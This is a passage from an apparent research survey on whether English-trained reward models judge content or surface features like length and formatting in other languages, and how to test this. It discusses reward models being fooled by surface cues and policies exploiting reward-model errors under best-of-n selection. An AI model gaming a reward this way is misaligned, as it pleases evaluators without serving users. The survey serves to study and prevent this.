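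With a judge like this, a shared preference for length would not inflate the win rate. In the worked example, a judge with w = −0.2 would give the surface-only reward model a win rate of about 40%. The judge would also undervalue a reward model that improved answers by adding useful detail. A low win rate can therefore be as misleading as a high one, so researchers need to measure the direction of a judge's bias before interpreting either.

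If an aligned policy wins with both a judge that favours long answers and one that favours short answers, length is unlikely to explain the wins. Quality estimation metrics can be used for this check only in translation, but researchers could look for LLM judges with opposite length biases on other tasks.

### Ways to control for the judge

The most important control is to have native speakers judge the answers, with instructions to ignore length and formatting. These instructions may not fully work. Dubois and colleagues note that people showed similar length and style biases in the data behind AlpacaEval, which is why its designers had not originally controlled for them. Removing the Markdown from both answers makes formatting easier to ignore, and asking raters to mark factual errors and missing information before they choose a winner directs their attention to content.

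Researchers should then check how often the raters chose the longer answer when they found no difference in content. They also need enough comparisons, because with only 100 per language pair, the result could easily be uncertain after correcting for length.

When LLM judges are necessary, researchers should choose them from families unrelated to the reward model, the policy and each other. Judges from different companies can still share errors, so measuring the overlap is a better test. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and the errors that judges share. In a transfer study, these examples should be in the target language and include conflict pairs. Training can also make a judge less sensitive to a known surface feature, as DIBJudge did for translationese, but it may leave other biases in place.

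Fu and Liu instructed their LLM judge to ignore length, but a judge may not follow that instruction. Researchers should therefore test whether the judge's choices change when they shorten or reformat an answer without changing its content.

Matching answers by length, described earlier for pairwise accuracy, also works for win rates. *reWordBench* (2025) used this control to compare a reward model trained to be more consistent with an ordinary one. It kept only pairs of answers, one obtained with each reward model through selection or training, whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The more consistent model had win rates of 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings. Length is therefore an unlikely explanation for the wins, but only 100 to 250 pairs remained in each setting, too few to distinguish 52% from no improvement. A full style match would also require similar formatting, which would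 leave even fewer pairs.

Researchers can score some tasks without a judge, by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution or running a program against tests. If best-of-n selection with an English-trained reward model raises the share of correct answers to problems written in Korean, a biased judge cannot be the reason. The reward model might still have relied on formulas or code, and success in mathematics does not show that it can recognise helpful advice. For tasks closer to ordinary conversation, researchers could ask questions about a supplied Korean document, have native speakers list the relevant facts in advance, and count how many of them each answer gets right.

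## A combined test against a surface-only rival

A control for length or translationese removes one kind of cue, so a reward model can pass every such control and still rely on several weak cues together. Suppose five surface features each predict people's choices in 60% of pairs, with independent errors. Choosing the answer that at least three of them favour would be right in 68% of pairs. That is slightly higher than the 66.5% accuracy of Wu and colleagues' English reward model on Turkish summaries.

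A stronger test compares the reward model with a rival that uses all the known surface features at once. It has five parts:

1. Fit a surface-only baseline to the source preferences, then apply it to the target without retraining, exactly like the reward model.
2. Report the reward model's accuracy separately for conflict pairs, in which the baseline favours the rejected answer, and for all other pairs.
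3. Predict people's choices in the target from both scores, and measure what the reward model adds.
4. Build a set of answers in each language in which content and appearance vary independently.
5. Run null controls, which take away something the reward model should need and check whether its accuracy falls.

### Fitting the surface-only baseline

The baseline is a miniature reward model that can detect only surface features. Researchers measure the length of each answer, its list items, headings and bold type, its shares of English and code, its fluency, and whether it contains refusal phrases. With these features written as f₁, f₂ and so on, the baseline's score is

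s(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + …

Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the source preferences from the difference in score between the two answers. Reward models use the same training loss, so the comparison is fair.

After fitting, the weights stay fixed and may not be tuned to the target preferences. Researchers may still rescale each feature by its usual spread in the target language, since this needs no labels. If the claim is based on a win rate, the baseline should also pick from the same best-of-n samples, and the same judge should compare its picks with the unaligned policy's answers.

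English-only preference data cannot provide a weight for the share of English. A second, more generous baseline can estimate that weight from part of the target data and be tested on the rest. Detecting refusal phrases requires a list from native speakers of each language. Researchers could measure fluency as the average log-probability a separate language model gives each token. Fluency is only partly a surface feature, since a factual error can also make a text less predictable, so results are worth reporting both with and without it.

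*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes a similar baseline within a collection of human conversations. The researchers estimated how text features related to people's ratings in the first turn, then used those weights to predict choices in later turns, where both answers came from the same model. The weights correctly predicted 54.8% of 17,908 choices, and the effects of length and refusal language kept their direction. The features included relevance and coherence, so even this modest accuracy can't be attributed to surface features alone. Surface features would probably predict more when different models write the two answers, because the answers would differ more in style.

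The automatic search by Ravuru and Srivastava can extend the list of features. Another cue, which is easy to overlook, is which model wrote the answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after separating them by training data. A reward model built on Llama might therefore favour Llama's answers in several languages. Researchers can add the model that wrote each answer to the baseline as a feature, or use only pairs in which one model wrote both answers.

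### Accuracy on conflict pairs

Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench by one feature at a time. FsfairX was right on 93% of pairs when the preferred answer had more paragraphs and 76% when it had fewer. For exclamation marks, the figures were 91% and 71%. For word overlap with the prompt, they were 79% and 82%, a small gap in the opposite direction. These splits overlap, since an answer with more paragraphs is often longer too. Splitting by the baseline's combined score instead gives a single set of conflict pairs.

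This split can change how we judge a reward model. The hypothetical reward model for Turkish scores 70% over 1,000 pairs and its baseline scores 65%, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but the reward model scores only 33% on conflict pairs.

Even an excellent reward model will score well below 100% on conflict pairs, because wrong labels are more common there. Suppose the better answer is also the better-looking one in 70% of pairs, and 15% of labels are wrong at random. Then 29% of conflict pairs have the wrong label, compared with 7% of the others. A perfect reward model would score 71% on conflict pairs and 93% on the rest. A second annotator with the same error rate would match the labels on 65% of conflict pairs and 80% of the rest. Researchers should therefore have several native speakers relabel the conflict pairs and report human agreement for both groups.

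Reward models can also score differently on conflict pairs from ordinary votes than on pairs that researchers construct. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on both kinds. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B did best on the Hard comparisons in *RM-Bench*, at 60%, but was right on only 23% of the pairs in which people had voted for the shorter, plainer answer. InternLM2-7B scored 58% on the Hard comparisons and 51% on the vote pairs. In *RM-Bench*, the worse answer usually contains a known error, whereas a vote can reflect taste or carelessness. A transfer study needs both kinds of pair, because the reward model should predict people's ordinary preferences, but only constructed pairs make clear why one answer is better.

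### What the reward model adds to the baseline

The regression that controls for length extends easily to the whole baseline. In the target language, researchers fit

P(first answer preferred) = σ(c₁Δr + c₂Δs),

where Δr is the difference between the two answers in reward score and Δs is the difference in baseline score. As with length alone, a clearly positive c₁ means that the reward score adds information. Researchers should confirm this on new prompts, by checking that predictions improve when they include Δr. In a stricter version, they fit a separate weight for every surface feature to the target data, which gives the surface explanation an advantage that the reward model never had.

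If the reward model gives appearance about as much weight as people do, the baseline adds little and c₂ is near zero. A negative c₂ suggests that the reward model gives appearance more weight than people do, so the regression subtracts some of it, and a positive c₂ suggests that the reward model gives appearance less weight.

A positive c₁ does not prove that the additional information concerns content. The reward model may respond to a cue that the baseline omits, such as a confident tone, or detect formatting more precisely than the baseline measures it. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to control the content and appearance of the answers themselves.

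### Varying content and appearance separately

The simplest crossed set has four answers to each prompt: good and plain, good and elaborate, bad and plain, bad and elaborate. Writing r for the reward score, researchers can calculate two effects:

content effect = ½ [r(good, plain) − r(bad, plain) + r(good, elaborate) − r(bad, elaborate)],

surface effect = ½ [r(good, elaborate) − r(good, plain) + r(bad, elaborate) − r(bad, plain)].

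An example from *RM-Bench* contains three of the four answers. The question is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19. Liu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common such cases are.

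*RM-Bench* also describes how to vary content. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The comparison for dangerous requests is less well controlled. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model could tell them apart by which model wrote them.

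For a transfer study, the answers should be written directly in each language, with similar kinds of error in all of them. Raw scores should be compared only within a language, because Zhou and colleagues found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that score levels shift between languages. Dividing the content and surface effects by the standard deviation of scores in each language makes them easier to compare across languages. If the content effect is 1.0 standard deviations in English and 0.2 in Korean, while the surface effect is 0.5 in both, the reward model's preference for surface features has transferred fully, but most of its sensitivity to content has not.

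### Why both versions should be rewritten

Counterfactual rewriting is the usual way to vary surface features, but it rarely changes only the intended one. The rewriting model may also correct spelling, smooth the grammar or alter the tone, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures the combined effect of all these changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. Suppose an answer has headings. The rewriter first removes them, then puts headings back into the result. The reward model scores the two rewritten versions, and the original drops out of the comparison. If Re(y, 0) is the answer rewritten without the feature and Re(y, 1) is the answer rewritten with it, the two methods estimate the effect of the headings as

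single rewrite: r(y) − r(Re(y, 0)),

double rewrite: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)).

If an answer starts without headings, the rewriter adds them and then removes them. The effect of headings on the score is the average difference between the scores of the versions with and without them, taken over all the answers. Both versions have been rewritten, so spelling corrections affect both and cancel out.

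Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one, and GPT-4o corrected the typos while rewriting the opening. In one example, FsfairX scored the original −7.6 and both the first and second rewrites −5.6. From these scores, the single-rewrite method would give a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite method correctly gives no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

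For real reward models, comparing the scores of long and short answers gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Some apparent length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the texts were in English, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement for a new reward model or language.

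In *RM-Bench*, only the plainer versions of the answers are rewrites, so the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy may include side effects of rewriting. Double rewriting would make the versions more comparable. GPT-4o would restore the Markdown to the plain-text versions, and these rewrites would replace the originals.

Double rewriting assumes that the unintended changes are similar in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption could easily fail outside English. For example, a rewriter might introduce English words when it adds headings to a Hindi answer but not when it removes them. Researchers can check the method by resampling the answers so that headings become more or less associated with another feature, such as length, and seeing whether the estimate stays about the same. Native speakers should also check that the rewrites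 preserve the meaning.

### Null controls

Hewitt and Liang developed the best-known precedent for this kind of control for probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal states. A probe with high accuracy may have found the property in the model, or it may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

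selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the random tags. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to interpret probe accuracy.

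Random labels are not a sufficient control on their own. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, although other evidence in the paper suggested that the probe was learning very little. The language model's internal states already identify each word, which helps with any task that depends on word identity. A good control therefore needs a clear account of which information it removes and which it leaves in place.

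#### Shuffled labels

The simplest version for reward models is to shuffle the source labels, retrain and test on the target. Accuracy averaged over several shuffles should be close to 50%. If it isn't, the procedure probably has a fault, such as counting ties as correct.

A more useful version keeps the surface cues and removes all other information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control to test whether probes detected success in a model's internal states or only the position of each state in a chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as informative as before. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases.

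Researchers could adapt the idea to preferences as follows:

1. Group the source pairs by the size of the baseline's score gap.
2. In each group, find how often people chose the answer that the baseline favours.
3. Assign new labels at random, so that the favoured answer wins just as often as before.
4. Train a reward model on these labels and test it on the target.

The listed surface features now predict the label as well as they did in the real data, but content no longer adds anything. The real reward model's selectivity is its target accuracy minus that of this control model. Unlike the simple baseline, the control model can detect surface features in whatever way a large language model does. It may also learn something about content, because better answers often look better, so the comparison is somewhat conservative.

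#### Removing the prompt

Whether an answer is good usually depends on the request, so a reward model that ignores the prompt misses something important. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question before a reward model scored solutions to mathematics problems. Without selection, the policy averaged 64.4% over four benchmarks. Picking the best of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5% when the reward model had the question and 66.1% when it did not. The gain without the question was therefore about four fifths of the gain with it, though it was only about half when there were four solutions to choose from.

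The reward model may still be able to use a prompt. When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong questions, the scores changed more than when they removed the question. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a related test in which reward models scored the same response under its own prompt and under others. Its own prompt gave the highest score in 94% to 97% of cases. When the researchers replaced the response with a fixed reply, the original prompt beat random ones no more often than chance.

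Reward models can therefore recognise an answer to the wrong question, but they may use the prompt little when both answers are on topic. A written solution to a mathematics problem also tends to reveal the question, so a reward model can check the reasoning without the prompt. If accuracy in the target language or domain barely falls when the prompt is removed, researchers should look at the items on which people need the prompt to choose. If accuracy doesn't fall on those items either, that would be a serious warning that the model may be relying on surface features.

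#### The base model without preference training

A reward model starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal about good and bad text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of a reward model's preferences come from that earlier training. It compared two reward models from the same developer, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, that had the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama model favoured "Freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to such words, and it appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

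Scoring one-word answers is very different from testing transfer, but the result shows why the base model should be one of the controls. Researchers can score each answer by the average log-probability per token that the base model gives it, and also ask an instruction-tuned version to choose the better answer. If these methods reach 68% accuracy in the target language and the reward model reaches 70%, the English preference data have added little. The reward model may still be useful in that language, but it would be wrong to attribute its accuracy to the transfer of a preference learned in English.

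### How many pairs the test needs

An accuracy p measured on n independent pairs has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Wu and colleagues had only 135 validation pairs for Russian dialogue, so the Russian reward model's accuracy of 64.4% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin is about 3 points for either the 699 Spanish pairs or the 1,026 English pairs.

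Comparing the reward model with the baseline requires a different formula, because both predictors judge the same pairs. Pairs on which they agree cannot separate them. Only the disagreements matter, and in each of these exactly one of them is right. If d is the share of pairs on which they disagree and δ is the reward model's lead in accuracy, the number of pairs needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

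The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a lead of size δ. With disagreement on 30% of pairs and a lead of 5 points,

n = 7.84 × (0.30 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 930.

Wu and colleagues' reward models disagreed with the length rule on 27.4% of examples, so a disagreement rate of 30% is realistic. At that rate, the smallest lead the test could reliably detect is about 13 points on the Russian set, 6 on the Spanish set and 5 on the English set.

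The number of pairs also depends on how the reward model works. The table again uses the 1,000 invented Turkish pairs, on which the baseline is right 65% of the time.

| | Reward model that relies heavily on appearance | Reward model blind to appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Disagreements with the baseline | 181 | 440 |
| Share of disagreements in which the reward model is right | 64% | 56% |
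| Pairs needed to detect a 5-point lead | about 560 | about 1,370 |

The reward model that ignores appearance needs more than twice as many pairs as the more superficial model to show the same lead over the baseline, because it disagrees with the baseline more often and the extra disagreements add noise. A small study could therefore find a significant lead for the more superficial model and miss an equal lead for the better one, so a significance test on overall accuracy is not a sound basis for choosing between them.

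Conflict pairs need a separate sample-size calculation. Researchers need about 195 of them to distinguish 60% accuracy from 50%. If 35% of all pairs are conflict pairs, that means about 560 pairs in total. The Russian set would contain about 47 conflict pairs, giving a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but a crossed set yields several comparisons from each prompt, and those tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, and add new prompts rather than more versions of the same answers.

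Testing many languages also makes a chance result more likely. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of languages. With 23 languages, detecting a 5-point lead then requires about 1,800 pairs per language. *M-RewardBench* has 2,869 items per language, which is enough, but its individual categories may be too small.

### When surface features carry real quality

Controlling for length can remove useful detail, and controlling for other surface features has a similar problem. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and an apology may accompany a correct refusal.

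The combined test leaves the reward model's scores unchanged and measures how much of the model's success needs an explanation other than appearance. Suppose, with a measure of fit between 0 and 1, the surface-only baseline alone explains 0.10 of people's choices, the reward model alone explains 0.12, and the two together explain 0.15. The reward model adds 0.05 that the baseline cannot explain, and the baseline adds 0.03. The remaining 0.07 is common to both. It could come from real quality that shows on the surface or from appearance alone, so researchers should report it separately and not count it as evidence for either explanation.

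The crossed set can help divide the common part if people also judge it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate five features in English answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, so people largely shared the models' preference for lists. The models disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

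A reward model's preference for a surface feature should therefore count as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's own preference. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The human figures are approximate because there were only 100 pairs per feature. Speakers of another language may also have different tastes, so a transfer study would need to collect these judgments again in each target language.

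The objection does limit what a negative result can prove. If good content and good appearance almost always occur together in the test pairs, the reward model may add nothing to the baseline even though it judges content well. A failure in the regression then shows only that those pairs cannot separate the two explanations. A failure on the crossed set is much stronger evidence that the model relies on surface features, as long as people can tell the good answers from the bad ones.

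### What each pattern of results permits

| Results in the target | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The intervals are too wide to exclude either no lead or a useful one | None yet. The study needs more pairs. |
| The reward model has no lead over the baseline, c₁ is near zero and the intervals are narrow | The listed surface features are enough to account for the accuracy. There is no evidence that judgment of content transferred, though the crossed set could still provide some. |
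| The reward model leads the baseline but scores far below human agreement on conflict pairs, and c₂ is negative | Some information beyond the listed features transferred, but appearance has too much influence. Best-of-n could favour better-looking answers over better ones. |
| The reward model leads the baseline and c₁ is positive, but the content effect in the crossed set is close to zero | The lead may come from an unlisted cue, or from a kind of quality that the crossed set does not vary. |
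| The surface effect is as large as in the source, but the content effect is much smaller | The preference for appearance transferred better than the judgment of content. |
| The content effect is clear, but the base model does equally well without preference training | The model can judge content in the target. Nothing shows that the source preferences contributed. |
| The content effect is clear, but accuracy stays the same without the prompt, even on items where people need it | The reward model can judge some qualities of an answer by itself, but not whether the answer fits the request. |
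| The reward model leads the baseline, approaches human agreement on conflict pairs, has a clear content effect, and beats all the null controls | Judgment of content transferred, for these languages, tasks and kinds of error. The listed surface features cannot explain the result. |

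## What would count as evidence of a learned preference concept

If an English-trained reward model passes the combined test in Korean, the listed surface features cannot explain its accuracy. The claim that it has learned a preference concept is stronger, because it requires something inside the model to track what people value in an answer despite changes in wording, layout or language, and to change when the valued content does.

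The accuracy could still have other sources. The reward model may rely on a cue that nobody listed, or score fluent text higher in any language. It may also use factual knowledge that the base model had before preference training.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) give an example of an unlisted cue in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning and looked for internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that separated the two groups. The features they selected separated them well, but much of the difference was whether the solution was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, the presence of the box and whether the reasoning section was closed ranked a random high-reward solution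 above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier that used length alone did so 60% of the time, so controlling for length would have removed only part of the problem.

Knowledge of what is true is harder to set aside, because people do value correct answers. The reward model may have learned to favour correct answers from the English comparisons, or the base model may have favoured them anyway.

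### The best argument for a concept

Testing a reward model in another language is a control that removes more surface cues at once than most controls within English. A model trained on English comparisons can learn to favour particular English words and phrases, but a Turkish answer contains almost none of them. If the model is accurate in Turkish, that accuracy can't depend on English vocabulary or on most of English grammar.

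Wu and colleagues also use the mismatch to explain why a foreign reward model sometimes produced the better policy. They call it a regularisation effect, meaning that a policy is less likely to overfit to a reward model's errors when those errors concern words in another language.

The word-based regression described earlier is one piece of evidence. Words alone explained 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65) when a reward model judged text in its own language and 63% when it judged text in another.

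The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. If changing the language disabled most word-level cues, the scores should have become much harder to predict from words. Multilingual models tend to represent words with the same meaning similarly, so a preference for an English word may carry over to its Turkish equivalent. A regression on word counts can also pick up length, which can be a cue in any language.

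Wu and colleagues also point out that foreign reward models beat the target language's own much less often when a target-language reward model was the evaluator. They think this evaluator made the same errors that the policy had exploited. But if one reward model both selects the best-of-n answers and evaluates them, its own selections must score highest, so a foreign model's selections could not score higher whether or not the hypothesis is true.

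The regularisation hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A better test would increase n for one language pair at a time and check whether human ratings start to fall at a higher n with the foreign reward model than with the same-language one. Even a positive result would apply only to cues tied to a particular language, because length, lists, headings and boxed answers work the same way in Turkish as in English.

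### A test with two halves

A reward model that has learned a preference concept should behave as follows in every language tested:

1. When the surface of an answer changes and its content does not, the score stays about the same.
2. When the valued content changes and the surface does not, the score moves in the direction that people prefer.

Both halves can be expressed as numbers. Let D be the usual score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a language. Then

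surface shift = average of |r(x, y) − r(x, restyled y)| / D,

content shift = average of (r(x, better y) − r(x, worse y)) / D.

The surface shift should be near zero and the content shift clearly positive. The surface shift uses absolute values because signed changes can cancel out. If restyling raised half the scores by 1 point and lowered the other half by 1 point, the average change would be zero, but the rankings would be unreliable.

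The crossed set of answers described earlier can supply the pairs. To provide evidence of a learned concept, the test also needs kinds of restyling and content that played no part in training or choosing the reward model. Some content changes should affect something other than truth, such as whether an answer suits a beginner or warns about a danger. Native speakers should confirm that they value each change, since some preferences differ between cultures.

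#### Existing evidence on each half

*reWordBench* tests the first half in English. It alters RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, including paraphrasing and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A standard reward model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% in chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% in reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by about 5 points in each category.

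In RewardBench's mathematics items, the final answer always appears in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Both formats can survive translation, so the same cue could inflate mathematics scores in any translated version of the benchmark.

Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more stable. Its drop in accuracy on altered chat items shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points, although its accuracy on the original items also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. A reward model can be stable just by reacting to very little, so evidence of a learned preference concept must also show that its scores change when the quality of a response changes.

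In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the second half. They changed only the final answer in mathematics solutions, with 700 edits that made a correct answer wrong and 700 that made a wrong answer correct. The table shows how often the score moved in the right direction.

| Reward model | Correct answer made wrong | Wrong answer made correct |
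|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| InfoRM, trained to discard irrelevant information | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM, their own method | 86.1% | 86.6% |

InfoRM's average score still moved slightly in the right direction, which may mean that many of its scores didn't change. InfoRM may have discarded the final answer along with the irrelevant information.

The second column of results is more informative than the first. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one also makes it contradict the working above it, so a reward model could lower the score just by detecting the contradiction. Correcting a wrong answer usually creates a contradiction too, yet CausalRM usually raised the score, so something other than consistency must have favoured the correct answer. However, the researchers built CausalRM from a model already trained on mathematics, so it may have encoded many of the answers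 before any training on preferences.

#### Isolating the content

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use both halves of the test as training data. A language model makes an answer better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. They acknowledge that these edits may also change surface features, which are difficult to hold fixed when content changes. To counter this, they also train the reward model to score two answers equally when both are paired with an unrelated question.

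Researchers can improve a test for a learned preference by measuring the reward model's score gap between two answers under their own question and again under an unrelated one. If the gap is almost as large under the unrelated question, it probably comes from fluency or some other general property of the text. Correcting for the gap under the unrelated question may also remove part of a real preference for truth, because a false statement is still false under another question.

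### What internal measurements can show

A reward model could pass both halves by using a separate set of rules for each language. Researchers have to examine the model's internal states to find out whether it relies on the same internal feature in every language.

Hong and colleagues examined internal states when they measured how far a reward model's representations of the same passage in five languages had collapsed together. The last internal state for each version gave them five vectors. From the singular values of the matrix formed by these vectors, σ₁ to σ₅, they calculated

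f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

If all five vectors are identical, f is 1. If they have equal lengths and are all perpendicular to each other, f is 0.2. A higher value means the model distinguishes less between the languages.

Comparing f before and after preference training shows how much of the base model's handling of languages survived. It does not measure preference, because the passages had no preferred or rejected versions. The base model would match its own value perfectly despite learning nothing from the preference comparisons. Hong and colleagues also observed that the two base models' word-fragment embeddings have similar sizes across languages, but this too describes the models before preference training.

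A closer measure would be to subtract the internal state for a rejected answer from the state for the preferred one, and check whether the difference points the same way in every language. Even if it does, the shared direction could represent a shared bias, like that of the LLM judges that favoured text closer to English.

#### Why labels are not enough

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why it is risky to assume that an internal direction represents the concept it is named after. Most reward models calculate the score as a weighted sum of the values in the final internal state, so researchers can shift that state along a direction and measure how the score changes. In one Skywork reward model, a "helpfulness" direction raised the score by 0.85 points per unit, "verbosity" by 0.91, "confidence" by 0.77 and "hedging" by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so the directions may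 share some property that none of the names describes.

Nadaf also compared how much each part of the model appeared to contribute to the score with the effect of replacing that part's activity. For one helpfulness pair, the last layers seemed to contribute most, but replacing activity in the first layer had the largest effect. Across three pairs, the rankings by contribution and by replacement effect had an average correlation of −0.26. Three pairs are a very small sample, but the mismatch is a reason not to infer causes from contributions alone.

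#### Finding and suppressing style features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, go beyond observation by changing the features themselves. They use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama-3.1-8B. These convert an internal state into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and can convert the list back. The method works as follows:

1. Generate 500 answers with Markdown and remove the formatting from a copy of each, leaving the words unchanged.
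2. Run both versions through the reward model and record how strongly each feature responds.
3. Rank the features, favouring those with a large and consistent difference between the two versions, and keep the top ten.
4. When scoring new answers, set these features to zero, convert the list back into an internal state and let the reward model continue from there.

Across six reward models, accuracy on the Hard comparisons in *RM-Bench* rose by 7.3 points on average. Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points, as expected when a model loses a helpful shortcut, and Normal accuracy changed by about 1 point. A cruder edit, which subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers without using an autoencoder, reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, evidently because it also removed information about content.

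Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3 of 32, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold type. Korean text uses the same asterisks, so this feature probably responds there too. A feature can therefore be shared across languages and affect the score without representing anything people value.

Preference features may be harder to find with these tools. The autoencoders reproduced the reward models' internal states well only up to layer 9. In the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. Researchers will probably have to train autoencoders on the later layers of the reward model itself to find these features.

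*SAFER* (2025) compares feature activity between chosen and rejected answers in safety data, then uses GPT-4o to identify which features concern safety. These are better candidates for preference concepts than formatting features because they are meant to reflect content people value. But a feature labelled "safety" may respond only to the wording of refusals, so researchers should check it by adding and removing apologies, as suggested earlier for reward scores.

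### What the mathematical guarantees assume

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that the factors people value can be recovered from data. They assume that hidden factors generate each text and that some of these are spurious. They call the non-spurious factors identifiable if the data determine them, apart from a reversible change in how they are encoded. The paper gives two versions of the result, which rest on different assumptions.

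One version of the theorem assumes that researchers can measure a variable related to the spurious factors, such as length, and that the spurious factors vary enough with it. The method then recovers the factors that are statistically independent of length. But useful detail is not independent of length, so the method would treat it as spurious too.

The other version needs no such measurement, but it needs several people whose judgments depend on different factors. Each person's reward must be a linear function of those factors. Everyone must care about all the genuine factors, and no spurious factor may influence everyone, because, as Ng and colleagues point out, one that did could not be distinguished from a genuine factor. Adding annotators who speak other languages therefore helps only if their superficial tastes differ. If people everywhere prefer longer answers, the data cannot show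 whether length is a bias or part of what they value.

Yang and colleagues prove a related theorem for data from several environments. Treating languages as the environments could give a formal argument for using a change of language as a control. The theorem requires every spurious factor to vary between environments, and the factors that determine reward to affect it in the same way in all of them. Markdown could easily violate the first condition, since chat models use it in much the same way in many languages. The theorem also requires the learned representation to have the same distribution in every environment, which would be the wrong requirement if the answers in some languages were really worse.

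Under their assumptions, these theorems specify what data would be sufficient to recover the right factors, but they do not show that an existing reward model has done so.

### An experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have identified a preference feature in one language and then changed it in another to see how a reward model's scores respond. The closest comparison is work on refusals in chat models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that an internal refusal direction transfers between languages to varying degrees.

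An experiment on reward models could work like this:

1. Train a reward model on English preferences, and train a sparse autoencoder on its later layers using text in many languages.
2. Choose a quality that people value, such as warning about a dangerous combination of medicines. Write English pairs that differ in this quality but match in length, format and tone.
3. Find features that respond to the quality and stay the same when only the surface changes. Use only English data for this step.
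4. Have native speakers write similar pairs in Korean, Turkish and other languages.
5. In each language, give the feature in the worse answer the value that it has in the better one, and score the worse answer again.
6. Repeat the fifth step with random features, formatting features and features that track fluency.

The result for each language is the share of the score gap that the change closes:

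share closed = (score of worse answer after the change − score before) / (score of better answer − score of worse answer before the change).

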